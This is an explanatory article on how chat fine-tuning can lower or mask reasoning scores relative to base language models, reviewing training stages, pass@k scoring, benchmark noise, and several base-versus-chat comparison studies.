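# How chat fine-tuning can suppress reasoning ability in base language models, and what that means for capability evaluations

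## Base models, chat models and how reasoning is scored

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers make one in two phases. In pretraining, they train the network on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is everything after that, and it usually produces a chat model (also called an instruct model), which follows instructions and holds a conversation. Most people use the chat model, and many evaluators test only that model.

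Post-training usually makes a model far more useful, and some kinds greatly raise its mathematics scores. But *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found that some chat models score below their own base models on mathematics. Anyone who judges what a model can do from its chat version alone needs to know whether a lower score means a lost ability. Answering that requires knowing how developers train these models and how testers score their output.

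### From base model to chat model

The network receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, its billions of numerical parameters, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens xₜ of the text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The Allen Institute for AI has published all of the models' data and code. After pretraining, the models went through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a stage of training on long documents.

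A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question, since questions on web pages are not always followed by answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and responds by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. In another example, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, but the output is not a usable answer because it runs on through scraps of news and web metadata. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of Llama, gives the name and the dates in office and stops.

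Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in turning a base model into a chat model. Developers collect example prompts, pair each with the desired answer, and continue training with the same next-token objective. They leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to produce answers rather than prompts. The updates are smaller than in pretraining. Lambert cites a peak learning rate (which scales each adjustment to the weights) of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for pretraining OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same institute, and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for its SFT. Because SFT makes smaller updates and uses little data, it is less likely to erase a skill entirely, though it still could.

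The second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model on people's preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard early recipe, which turned the base model GPT-3 into OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. For another 33,000 prompts, people ranked several outputs, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is a prediction of what a person would prefer, so a high-scoring answer isn't necessarily correct. From here on, "chat fine-tuning" means SFT on instructions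 and conversations, with or without RLHF.

Reasoning training came later and rewards correct answers directly. In its main form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers and gives correct ones a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely and returns to the same problems, sometimes hundreds of times. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made the method famous. If the starting model fails a problem every time, all its solutions get the same reward, so training has no basis for making one more likely than another. For this reason, many developers keep only the problems that the model already solves in 20 to 80% of attempts. RLVR therefore starts from correct solutions that the model can already reach by chance. Developers can instead use SFT on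 long solutions written by a model that has already been through RLVR.

Reasoning training can bring very large gains. Ettinger and colleagues report a score of 96.2% on the MATH benchmark for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, their reasoning model, and 49.2% for the OLMo 2 chat model of the same size. Not all of that gap comes from reasoning training, because the two models were also built on different base models.

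The terms "base" and "chat" are also imprecise. The Olmo 3 team deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining, so their "base" model has already been trained on the kind of text used in post-training. Their chat model goes through SFT on long reasoning before SFT on its own instruction data because, as *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) explains, this improved its mathematics and code without making its answers longer. A base-to-chat comparison on a 2022 model may therefore measure something quite different from one on a 2026 model.

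### One problem in two formats

To get an answer from a base model, a tester writes a document that would naturally continue with an answer. The prompt below adapts two problems that Lambert uses to illustrate the technique.

> Question: Roger owns 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans holding 3 balls each. How many does he own now?
> Answer: The cans hold 2 × 3 = 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11.
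>
> Question: A cafeteria has 23 apples. The cooks use 20 for lunch and buy 6 more. How many apples are there now?
> Answer:

The model continues from the last colon. A prompt with worked examples is called few-shot, and one without them is called zero-shot. Testers commonly use three to eight examples, but this prompt has only one to save space. The tennis-ball example shows the model where to put its final answer. It also includes the intermediate steps that lead to the answer, which are called a chain of thought.

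A chat model typically receives the apple problem alone, inside a chat template. Special markers open and close the user's turn, which contains the question, and another marker opens the assistant's turn. The model writes from there until it produces the marker that closes its turn. A system message with general instructions often comes first. If the tester doesn't add an instruction to think step by step, the model's habits from post-training determine whether it works through the subtraction and addition or simply writes "9".

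Writing out the steps hardly matters for a simple problem about apples, but it can matter a lot on longer problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters to write out full solutions, and it solved 20.6% of their test problems. When they fine-tuned it to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%. The model is small and old by present standards, but the experiment isolates the effect of the written steps because the starting model and the problems were the same.

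The two formats also make it hard to compare the models fairly. A base model has been trained on little or no text with chat markers, and a chat model's fine-tuning data may include few plain documents with worked examples. A tester who gives both models the same prompt probably favours one of them. If each model instead gets the prompt that suits it best, the models differ in both prompt and training, and the tester cannot tell from the scores which one made the difference.

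### Sampling and pass@k

Since the model only produces probabilities, the tester also has to choose how to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling instead draws a token at random, with a setting called temperature, T, that controls how widely the draws spread. Temperature rescales each probability p in proportion to p^(1/T). If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

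A greedy answer gives one right or wrong per problem. With random draws a tester can ask for many answers and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the usual estimator. Draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

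where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain only wrong ones. Suppose a model writes 10 answers to a problem and 2 are correct. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of the answers, and C(8, 3) = 56 of those groups contain no correct one, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Pass@1 is just 2/10. A tempting shortcut is to plug the observed 0.2 into 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, which gives 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that this version is biased, and on average it comes out too low. The figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

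Pass@k can be far higher than a single-answer score. OpenAI's Codex, the program-writing model in that paper, solved 28.8% of its test problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Pass@k also favours varied answers, since a hundred near-identical answers are hardly better than one. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature, a setting that controls how much the samples vary, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

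The same fine-tuning can therefore raise one score and lower another. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same problems, its accuracy with a single answer kept rising, but the share of problems it solved within 100 guesses peaked in the first few passes and then fell sharply. They attributed the fall to the model becoming overconfident and covering fewer of the possible solutions. Whether fine-tuning hurt that model depends on k, the number of guesses allowed.

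### The benchmarks and their margins of error

GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released with the same paper, has about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems in grade-school arithmetic, each needing two to eight steps. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes MATH as a collection of 12,500 competition-style problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues drew at random from the test portion of MATH in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a yearly contest for strong high-school students, with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

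Scores are less precise on tests with fewer questions. If a model solves a fraction p of such problems, the standard error from the choice of n questions is √(p(1−p)/n). For a model that solves half, this is about 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 2.2 on MATH-500 and 9 on the 30 questions of a year with two AIME papers, so a gap of a few points on AIME means very little. Random sampling of the model's answers adds more noise. Lambert reports standard deviations between 0.25 and 1.5 points for most of the Olmo 3 team's post-training evaluations, even with the set-up held fixed, and notes that a new prompt or new sampling settings can change a score by more than that.

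Grading introduces errors that adding more questions will not average out. A program usually searches the output for a final answer and compares it with the reference. It marks a correct answer wrong if the answer is not where it searches. Lambert warns that some formatting choices can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. Lightman and colleagues point out that a solution can also reach the right number through bad reasoning and still get full marks. They think it likely that some MATH problems were in their models' pretraining text, because people discuss those problems online. They saw no clear signs of memorised solutions, but could not rule out that the scores were slightly inflated.

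### Scores, abilities and possible causes of a loss

A score is the share of problems that a model gets right with a particular prompt, sampling method and grader. An ability is what the model can do under conditions that suit it. Ability can't be observed directly, and a low score does not establish an upper limit on it. Elicitation means using prompts, sampling, tools or further training to bring a model's score closer to its ability. In their survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) judge that gains from better prompting often reflect better elicitation rather than stronger reasoning.

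A suppressed ability no longer shows in ordinary use but returns with a different prompt or very little training, whereas the model has to learn an erased ability again. The distinction depends on what counts as "very little" training, which can be judged against how much a comparable model needs to learn the skill for the first time.

According to what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, post-training mostly amplifies valuable behaviour that the base model already has. If so, it can presumably suppress behaviour too. Lambert thinks the theory fits light post-training best, and is a weaker fit for frontier models whose training now uses a great deal of computing power for reinforcement learning.

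Several things could make a chat model score below its base model, and more than one may be at work in the same model:

- Fine-tuning may overwrite the weights on which the skill depends, which would erase the ability.
- The example solutions may follow a way of reasoning that is unfamiliar to the base model, so that the chat model imitates steps it cannot carry out reliably.
- Short, direct answers in the training data may leave the chat model with a habit of answering without reasoning first.
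- A chat template may resemble the pretraining text too little to bring out skills that the model picked up from that text.
- Fine-tuning may make the answers less varied, which costs little when a single answer counts and much more at pass@100.
- The measurement may be at fault, through a rigid grader, a prompt that suits only one of the two models, or test questions that leaked into training, in which case there may be no loss to explain.

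## Released chat models compared with their base models

One way to look for lost reasoning is to give the same test to a base model and to the chat model its developer made from it. Researchers have done this since at least 2022, with conflicting results that depend on the kind of problem, the training data and the prompt.

### An early loss and a partial remedy

When Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, its scores fell on several public benchmarks, notably SQuAD (questions about a short passage), DROP (similar questions that often require counting or adding up numbers from the passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene), and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax", a loss of performance that comes with training a model to do what its users intend. A high tax would worry them because it would give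 people a reason to prefer more capable models that lack this training.

Of the four, only DROP has much to do with arithmetic. The InstructGPT result shows that chat fine-tuning can lower scores on tasks it was not aimed at, but it is weak evidence about multi-step reasoning.

To reduce the tax, the team changed what the model was learning during the reinforcement learning stage. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

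E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here x is a user's prompt, y is the model's answer, and r is the reward model's score for that answer. The model in training gives the answer a probability π(y | x), and the earlier SFT model gives it π_SFT(y | x). The term with β is a KL penalty, which grows as the new model's answers drift from the SFT model's. The last term is the old pretraining objective, which is larger when the model predicts a piece of pretraining text z well. Each weight update then combines two gradients, one that improves the model's answers to users and one that keeps it predicting ordinary text well. Setting γ to zero gives RLHF without the pretraining mixture.

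Mixing in the pretraining gradients reduced the performance losses on all the benchmarks. InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Human raters liked the models about equally with and without the mixture.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of raising β, which holds the model closer to its starting point. This lowered the reward considerably, and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Measuring the drift from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model made little difference. A possible explanation is that the KL penalty acts only on answers to users' prompts, which may rarely exercise the skills that the benchmarks test, while the pretraining text covers far more. The experiment can't show whether plain RLHF had erased those skills or suppressed them, because mixing in pretraining text was used to prevent the loss, not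 to reverse it after it had happened.

### Word problems: a loss in LLaMA 2 and a gain in Tülu

*RESPROMPT* (Jiang, Shakeri and colleagues, 2023) provides a more direct comparison on reasoning. It proposes a new way to write the worked examples in a few-shot prompt. Each step in an ordinary chain of thought tends to build on the one just before it, while each step in the new format also repeats any earlier results it needs. Jiang and colleagues developed the method on Meta's base models but also ran it on LLaMA2-Chat-70B, the chat version of LLaMA2-70B.

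Both models answered questions from four tests. GSM8K is the set of grade-school problems described earlier. AQUA-RAT and MathQA contain mathematical word problems with five answer options. In SCONE, the model must track coloured chemicals in seven beakers through five steps of pouring, mixing and draining. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers, with the base model first.

| Prompt | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | MathQA | SCONE |
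|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, without written steps | 17.4 → 13.3 | 31.4 → 24.4 | 23.2 → 24.9 | 5.0 → 2.2 |
| Short chain of thought | 57.3 → 52.2 | 41.3 → 33.0 | 38.5 → 34.4 | not tested |
| Long chain of thought | 52.7 → 51.8 | 38.1 → 32.6 | 38.1 → 36.1 | 23.3 → 11.6 |
| ResPrompt | 65.3 → 61.1 | 44.4 → 30.7 | 39.2 → 39.6 | 24.3 → 16.3 |

(For the base model, Jiang and colleagues label the two chain-of-thought prompts "original" and "derived". These appear to be the same prompts as the "short" and "long" ones for the chat model.)

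The chat model did worse in 13 of the 15 comparisons. With the ResPrompt examples, the gap of 4.2 points on GSM8K is a little over twice its standard error, if we treat the two scores as independent. The gap on SCONE is about four times its standard error. AQUA-RAT has only 254 questions, so the standard error of the gap is over 4 points, but a gap of 13.7 points is still unlikely to be due to chance. On MathQA the two models score almost the same.

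The prompt format makes it unclear whether this is a loss of reasoning. The prompts that Jiang and colleagues print are plain text, with an instruction to answer the following questions and then a series of questions and answers. The paper mentions no chat template, so LLaMA2-Chat probably received the examples without the markers used in its fine-tuning, which would have suited the base model better. An analysis of the chat model's wrong answers might have shown whether it reasoned badly or merely failed to follow the pattern, but the paper analyses only the base model's errors.

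The format is unlikely to have caused a fixed penalty on every test, because the chat model sometimes scored higher than the base model on MathQA, which used the same layout. The choice of worked examples also changed the gap between the models, which on GSM8K was 5.1 points with the short examples and 0.9 points with the long ones.

Jiang and colleagues speculate that the chat model reasons less well because Meta fine-tuned it for purposes other than reasoning. They suggest that evaluators should ideally test reasoning on a base model or one fine-tuned specifically for reasoning. This is a reasonable precaution, but they base it on one pair of models and did not test their explanation.

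The same paper also contains a comparison that points the other way. Tülu, an early relative of the Tülu 3 model mentioned above, is a family of chat models built on the first generation of LLaMA. All of these scores are for GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the Tülu and ordinary chain-of-thought prompts:

| Model size (parameters) | LLaMA, chain of thought | LLaMA, ResPrompt | Tülu, chain of thought |
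|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.9 | 13.6 | 27.0 |
| 13 billion | 20.1 | 21.7 | 36.5 |
| 30 billion | 37.1 | 43.0 | 51.0 |
| 65 billion | 52.2 | 58.4 | 60.0 |

Fine-tuning raised the score at every size, by 16.1 points for the smallest model and 7.8 for the largest. Jiang and colleagues measured the LLaMA scores themselves but took the Tülu scores from the paper that introduced Tülu, so the set-ups may differ slightly. Such differences are unlikely to account for gains of 14 to 16 points.

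Tülu's training data are a likely reason for its gain on GSM8K. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which introduced Tülu, studied instruction datasets that include 100,000 examples with human-written chains of thought. Such examples train a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps on GSM8K. If some of the examples also resembled GSM8K problems, the gain would partly reflect familiarity with that kind of problem. A chat model trained mainly on conversation gets little of this training. The contrast with LLaMA2-Chat fits this explanation, but the two families also differ in their base models and kinds of training.

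The middle column of the table shows that, at 65 billion parameters, a better prompt raised the base model's score by 6.2 points, most of the 7.8-point gap between it and Tülu. At 7 billion, the better prompt closed only 2.7 points of a 16.1-point gap. So the largest base model could already do much of what fine-tuning appeared to teach, while the smallest either learned something new from fine-tuning or needed more than a better prompt to show an ability it already had.

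### Arithmetic without the words

Word problems test several skills at once. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) isolates calculation with a test called MATH 401. Its 401 expressions range from 5 + 9 to the product of two five-digit numbers, and include logarithms and long expressions with brackets. The grader takes the last number in the output, ignoring numbers in parentheses, and accepts it if it is within 0.001 of the right value.

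The test covered several models before and after fine-tuning. OPT-IML and BLOOMZ are versions of OPT and BLOOM that their developers fine-tuned to follow instructions, mostly for standard language tasks rather than conversation. The last two rows cover OpenAI models. Yuan and colleagues treat code-davinci-002, which OpenAI pretrained partly on program code, as the starting point for text-davinci-002.

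| Before | After | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion | OPT-IML-Max | 16.0 | 17.5 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | BLOOMZ | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| BLOOM, 3 billion | BLOOMZ | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | BLOOMZ | 7.2 | 12.7 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | BLOOMZ | 20.2 | 22.4 |
| code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 (SFT) | 21.7 | 42.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 (RLHF) | 42.9 | 56.6 |

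The only drop, in the smallest BLOOM model, was two problems out of 401. Some of the gains are also too small to mean much. The largest BLOOM model gained nine problems and OPT gained six. The 21-point rise from code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-002 is far larger than chance would explain. Yuan and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning and RLHF both help with arithmetic, but for the OpenAI models they could not separate the effect of the training method from that of any data OpenAI added.

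They tried up to five prompts on each model and reported its best result, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The prompts included an empty one, the word "Calculate:" and several LaTeX symbols that often come before formulas in scientific documents. Scores depended heavily on the prompt. LLaMA-65B scored 28.4% after a LaTeX command that opens an equation and 4.7% after "Calculate:". The largest BLOOMZ model's scores ranged from 11.7% to 22.4%, a spread almost five times the gain from its fine-tuning. Using the same prompt for every model could therefore have shown a large gain or a large loss for the same pair of base and fine-tuned models.

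The fine-tuned models also differed from their base models in how often they gave a number at all. The largest BLOOM gave no number for 18.5% of the expressions, compared with 4.7% for BLOOMZ. BLOOMZ produced a number for 55 more expressions but got only nine more right. At 1.7 billion parameters, the share without a number rose from 11.2% to 31.2% after fine-tuning, which may explain the small fall in accuracy. At 7.1 billion parameters, however, the fine-tuned model left out the number more often than the base model and still scored higher.

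### Counting gains and losses problem by problem

All the comparisons so far use average scores, which can hide large changes in which problems a model solves. If a chat model fails 15 problems that its base model solved and solves 15 that the base model failed, the average stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks individual questions through post-training, across nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 subject tests.

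For a test with N questions, they define two quantities:

F = (questions answered correctly before and wrongly after) / N

BT = (questions answered wrongly before and correctly after) / N

F is forgetting, and BT is "backward transfer", the effect of new training on older tasks. The term comes from research on models that learn several tasks in turn. If p is accuracy before the training and q is accuracy after it, then q − p = BT − F. Comparing average scores gives only this difference, not the separate values of BT and F.

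Multiple-choice tests need a correction because lucky guesses create false changes. Suppose each question has k options and a model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. A guess is wrong with probability (k − 1)/k, so on average there is one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong answers. The share of wrong answers before training is 1 − p, which makes the share of lucky guesses (1 − p)/(k − 1). For a lucky guess to look like forgetting, the later model must also get the question wrong, which happens with probability 1 − q if the two events are independent. This gives

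F_chance = [(1 − p) / (k − 1)] × (1 − q)

The same argument in reverse, with a wrong answer first and a lucky guess afterwards, gives

BT_chance = (1 − p) × [(1 − q) / (k − 1)]

The two expressions are equal. The corrected values are

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

BT_true = max(BT − BT_chance, 0)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly before fine-tuning and 70 after it, failing 15 that it used to get right and getting 5 right that it used to fail. Raw forgetting is then 15% and raw backward transfer is 5%. Subtracting the chance term, (0.20/3) × 0.30 = 2%, gives corrected forgetting of 13% and corrected backward transfer of 3%. Harmon and colleagues use an example with the same fall in accuracy but raw forgetting of 10%. They give the corrected figure as about 6%, but their formula gives 8%.

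They also calculate the most a model could forget, which is the share of answers it really knew: (kp − 1)/(k − 1). In the example this is (4 × 0.8 − 1)/3, or 73%. The same formula makes LLaMA2-Chat's loss on AQUA-RAT look more serious. If both models guess evenly among the five options when they don't know the answer, the share of answers known falls from 30.5% to 13.4%, while the share correct falls from 44.4% to 30.7%.

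The correction does not remove the noise from sampling. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a model solves each of a set of free-response problems half the time, both before and after fine-tuning, a quarter of them will look forgotten and another quarter newly learned. To check for this, they ran every test at least three times and calculated a stricter measure that counts a change only when two runs agree. On the multiple-choice tests, this measure closely tracked the guess-corrected one and showed the same overall trends.

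### Chat fine-tuning by subject and size

The table compares the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 chat models with their base models. Each cell gives forgetting, then backward transfer, both in percent and corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Subject | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 7.7 / 18.9 | 4.2 / 19.0 | 6.2 / 17.8 | 4.5 / 15.9 | 7.3 / 19.3 |
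| Mathematics, free response | 2.5 / 14.9 | 2.6 / 18.7 | 2.8 / 21.6 | 3.9 / 18.6 | 1.6 / 11.8 |
| Logic | 10.9 / 10.2 | 8.4 / 14.6 | 5.5 / 13.3 | 4.6 / 9.0 | 10.9 / 17.0 |
| Science and technology | 6.5 / 11.4 | 5.4 / 11.9 | 4.5 / 10.4 | 4.4 / 9.5 | 5.9 / 15.1 |
| Common sense | 7.0 / 10.8 | 5.4 / 17.5 | 3.9 / 8.7 | 3.7 / 7.5 | 6.9 / 11.2 |
| Language | 8.7 / 7.7 | 9.2 / 8.3 | 9.5 / 7.2 | 8.6 / 8.3 | 10.4 / 8.9 |
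| Liberal arts | 8.7 / 7.2 | 6.6 / 5.7 | 5.3 / 5.6 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 7.6 / 9.8 |
| Knowledge | 6.8 / 13.3 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 23.4 / 5.1 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 20.6 / 10.8 |
| Culture | 11.7 / 7.9 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 5.3 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 25.3 / 3.9 |
| All subjects | 8.5 / 10.5 | 8.2 / 11.0 | 8.0 / 8.9 | 6.7 / 8.2 | 10.8 / 11.4 |

In mathematics, the gains are at least twice the losses for every model, and often several times larger. Logic also improved, except in the smallest model, where gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The heavy losses are in knowledge and culture. Those labels are rather loose, because "culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, and "knowledge" includes an object-counting task.

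Forgetting in free-response mathematics could only be low, because the base models solved few of the problems in this group, which includes AIME and other hard competition problems. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 12.8% before chat fine-tuning and 28.9% afterwards. Its forgetting of 2.6% is a fifth of the problems it had solved at first. For Llama the proportion is over two fifths (1.6% out of 3.7%). Some of this must be sampling noise, but these chat models did lose some of what their base models could do.

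Larger models forgot less overall. Backward transfer rose slightly from 3 to 7 billion parameters, then declined, perhaps because the larger base models already answered more questions correctly. Harmon and colleagues write in one passage that backward transfer increases with size, but their summary and tables indicate that it falls among the larger models.

The results for Qwen2.5-Coder are less favourable. Alibaba made this family by continuing to pretrain Qwen2.5 on code, then fine-tuned each model into a chat version. Chat fine-tuning of the 3-billion-parameter coder produced 17.2% forgetting in logic and only 6.6% backward transfer. Its logic accuracy, corrected for guessing, fell from 41.2% to 25.3%. The 7-billion-parameter coder also lost more than it gained in logic (14.1% against 11.7%), while the two largest improved. All four coders gained in mathematics, and the gain on free-response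 problems grew with model size, from 9.3% to 24.1%. The same round of fine-tuning can therefore lower a model's score on one kind of reasoning and raise it on another.

These numbers again depend on the prompts as well as the models. The base models received worked examples. The chat models received instructions to reason step by step instead, in their chat template where one existed. This gave each model a format that suited it, except on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, where the base models had to answer without writing out any steps. MMLU supplies seven of the nine tasks in the multiple-choice mathematics group, so part of the gain in that row may come from letting only the chat model show its working. This problem doesn't affect the free-response row or most of the logic group.

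Harmon and colleagues first tested the coder base models with a chat template and no worked examples. The models seemed to have forgotten a great deal as a result of their training on code. Asked who the president of the United States was, a coder model might give a response followed by code, with the answer often somewhere in that output but hard for the grader to find. Much of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt contained worked examples. Harmon and colleagues warn that what they call forgetting may be a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has, and that backward transfer often reflects better elicitation.

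Their prompts and those of Jiang and colleagues favor different kinds of model. LLaMA2-Chat was tested in a format made for base models and mostly did worse than them, while the Qwen and Llama chat models were tested in their own format and mostly did better than their base models. This difference could explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, but it cannot explain all of it, since the Tülu models improved with worked examples and the small coding models got worse even with a prompt written for chat models. The same problem affects the 2026 comparison by Munjal and colleagues.

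### Different training from the same starting point

Some base models have more than one descendant, so different kinds of post-training can be compared from the same starting point. Alibaba used Qwen2.5 32B to make both an ordinary chat model and QwQ-32B, which went through reasoning training. On free-response mathematics, the chat model showed 3.9% forgetting and an 18.6% gain. QwQ showed 1.1% forgetting and a 54.8% gain, which raised accuracy from the base model's 18.7% to 72.3%. QwQ also had less forgetting and a larger gain than the chat model in logic. On culture, forgetting was about the same, at 15.7% for QwQ and 15.2% for the chat model.

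Harmon and colleagues found similar gains in models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1. The version based on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.7% to 52.4% on free-response mathematics, with only 0.6% forgetting. These gains from post-training are much larger than any loss in this section.

However, training on mathematics does not guarantee better reasoning in general. Two models in the study started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math. Alibaba's own version, which it trained with reinforcement learning, gained 23.6% on free-response mathematics, but its corrected accuracy in logic fell from 53.9% to 42.8%. DeepSeek's version gained 50.5% on the same mathematics problems and rose to 74.9% in logic. Harmon and colleagues read individual outputs and found that Alibaba's model often ignored prompt instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. When they used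 another language model instead of fixed search rules to find the answers, the losses of Alibaba's model shrank but did not disappear.

OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematical problems, shows an even sharper contrast. In logic, where its starting model had scored 42.5%, forgetting was 24.2% and the gain was 6.0%. In free-response mathematics, forgetting was 1.9% and the gain was 14.6%. Across the reasoning models, Harmon and colleagues found that a broad mix of training data was associated with less forgetting, but they found no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. Models trained on very little data changed little outside mathematics.

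### What unknown training data leave unexplained

Comparing two released models can show that one scores higher under certain conditions, but it rarely shows why. Meta and Alibaba published the weights of the models discussed here without the full data behind the chat versions, so an outside tester cannot change one part of the training and repeat it. A chat model may gain on GSM8K because its developer trained it on thousands of similar problems, and a loss on AQUA-RAT could have any of the causes listed earlier.

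Chat fine-tuning will also seem to add less if the base model has already trained on instructions and worked reasoning, as Olmo 3's has. If a company keeps its pretraining data secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of this text the data contain.

Developers test their models before release and can change the training when a score falls, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Released pairs may therefore understate how much a careless round of chat fine-tuning would reduce reasoning ability. Each pair also normally represents only one final training run, so a tester cannot see how much the result would vary if the developer trained the chat model again with the same data.

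The Tülu datasets are open, but fine-tuning on them changes the format and length of the answers and the subjects covered all at once. To find out which change raises or lowers a reasoning score, a researcher has to fine-tune several copies of the same base model and vary each of these separately.

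## A 2026 comparison in which base models won, and its measurement problems

Munjal and colleagues report larger losses for chat models than any in the previous section. They tested eight base models, each alongside the chat version its developer made from it. Three pairs are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two are from Meta's Llama 3 family. The other three are Hugging Face's SmolLM-3B, DeepSeek-V3.1, and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. The models range from 0.6 billion parameters to one trillion, for Kimi-K2.

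The comparison used four tests: GSM8K, MATH-500, MATH-Perturb Hard and MedCalc. MATH-Perturb Hard has 279 competition problems, altered so that the familiar solution no longer works. MedCalc has about 1,000 questions on 55 kinds of clinical calculation, such as a drug dose or a patient's risk of a disease. Every score is pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of the model's 20 answers is correct.

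### A gap that eight examples nearly closed

The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with the base model first and the chat model second.

| Model | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, eight examples | MedCalc, zero-shot | MedCalc, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 → 84.8 | 83.3 → 85.8 | 42.7 → 30.4 | 52.1 → 57.0 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 → 72.0 | 93.3 → 90.1 | 61.9 → 39.3 | 44.8 → 43.7 |
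| Llama3-3B | 56.7 → 61.9 | 73.9 → 81.3 | 62.1 → 28.9 | 46.4 → 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 → 67.9 | 93.0 → 96.1 | 52.1 → 56.8 | 72.4 → 67.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 → 67.0 | 96.2 → 97.4 | 70.1 → 60.2 | 79.1 → 76.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 → 58.2 | 95.4 → 91.5 | 51.7 → 44.9 | 61.6 → 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 → 69.9 | 97.1 → 95.8 | 63.0 → 65.8 | 79.0 → 74.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 → 67.6 | 97.9 → 95.8 | 76.2 → 70.1 | 89.4 → 74.8 |

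Without worked examples, the chat version of Llama3-70B scored 32.7 points below its base model on GSM8K, and the chat version of Kimi-K2 scored 31.2 points below. Only Llama3-3B's chat version scored higher than its base model, by 5.2 points. Gaps of 30 points are too large to be due to chance, because the standard error of each score is at most 1.4 points.

Adding eight worked examples to the prompt nearly removed the gap. Four chat models then scored higher than their base models and four scored lower, none by more than 3.9 points. Munjal and colleagues suggest that chat fine-tuning changes how prompts elicit a model's reasoning and makes the model depend more on examples. If they are right, fine-tuning suppresses the ability rather than removing it, since a different prompt brings it back.

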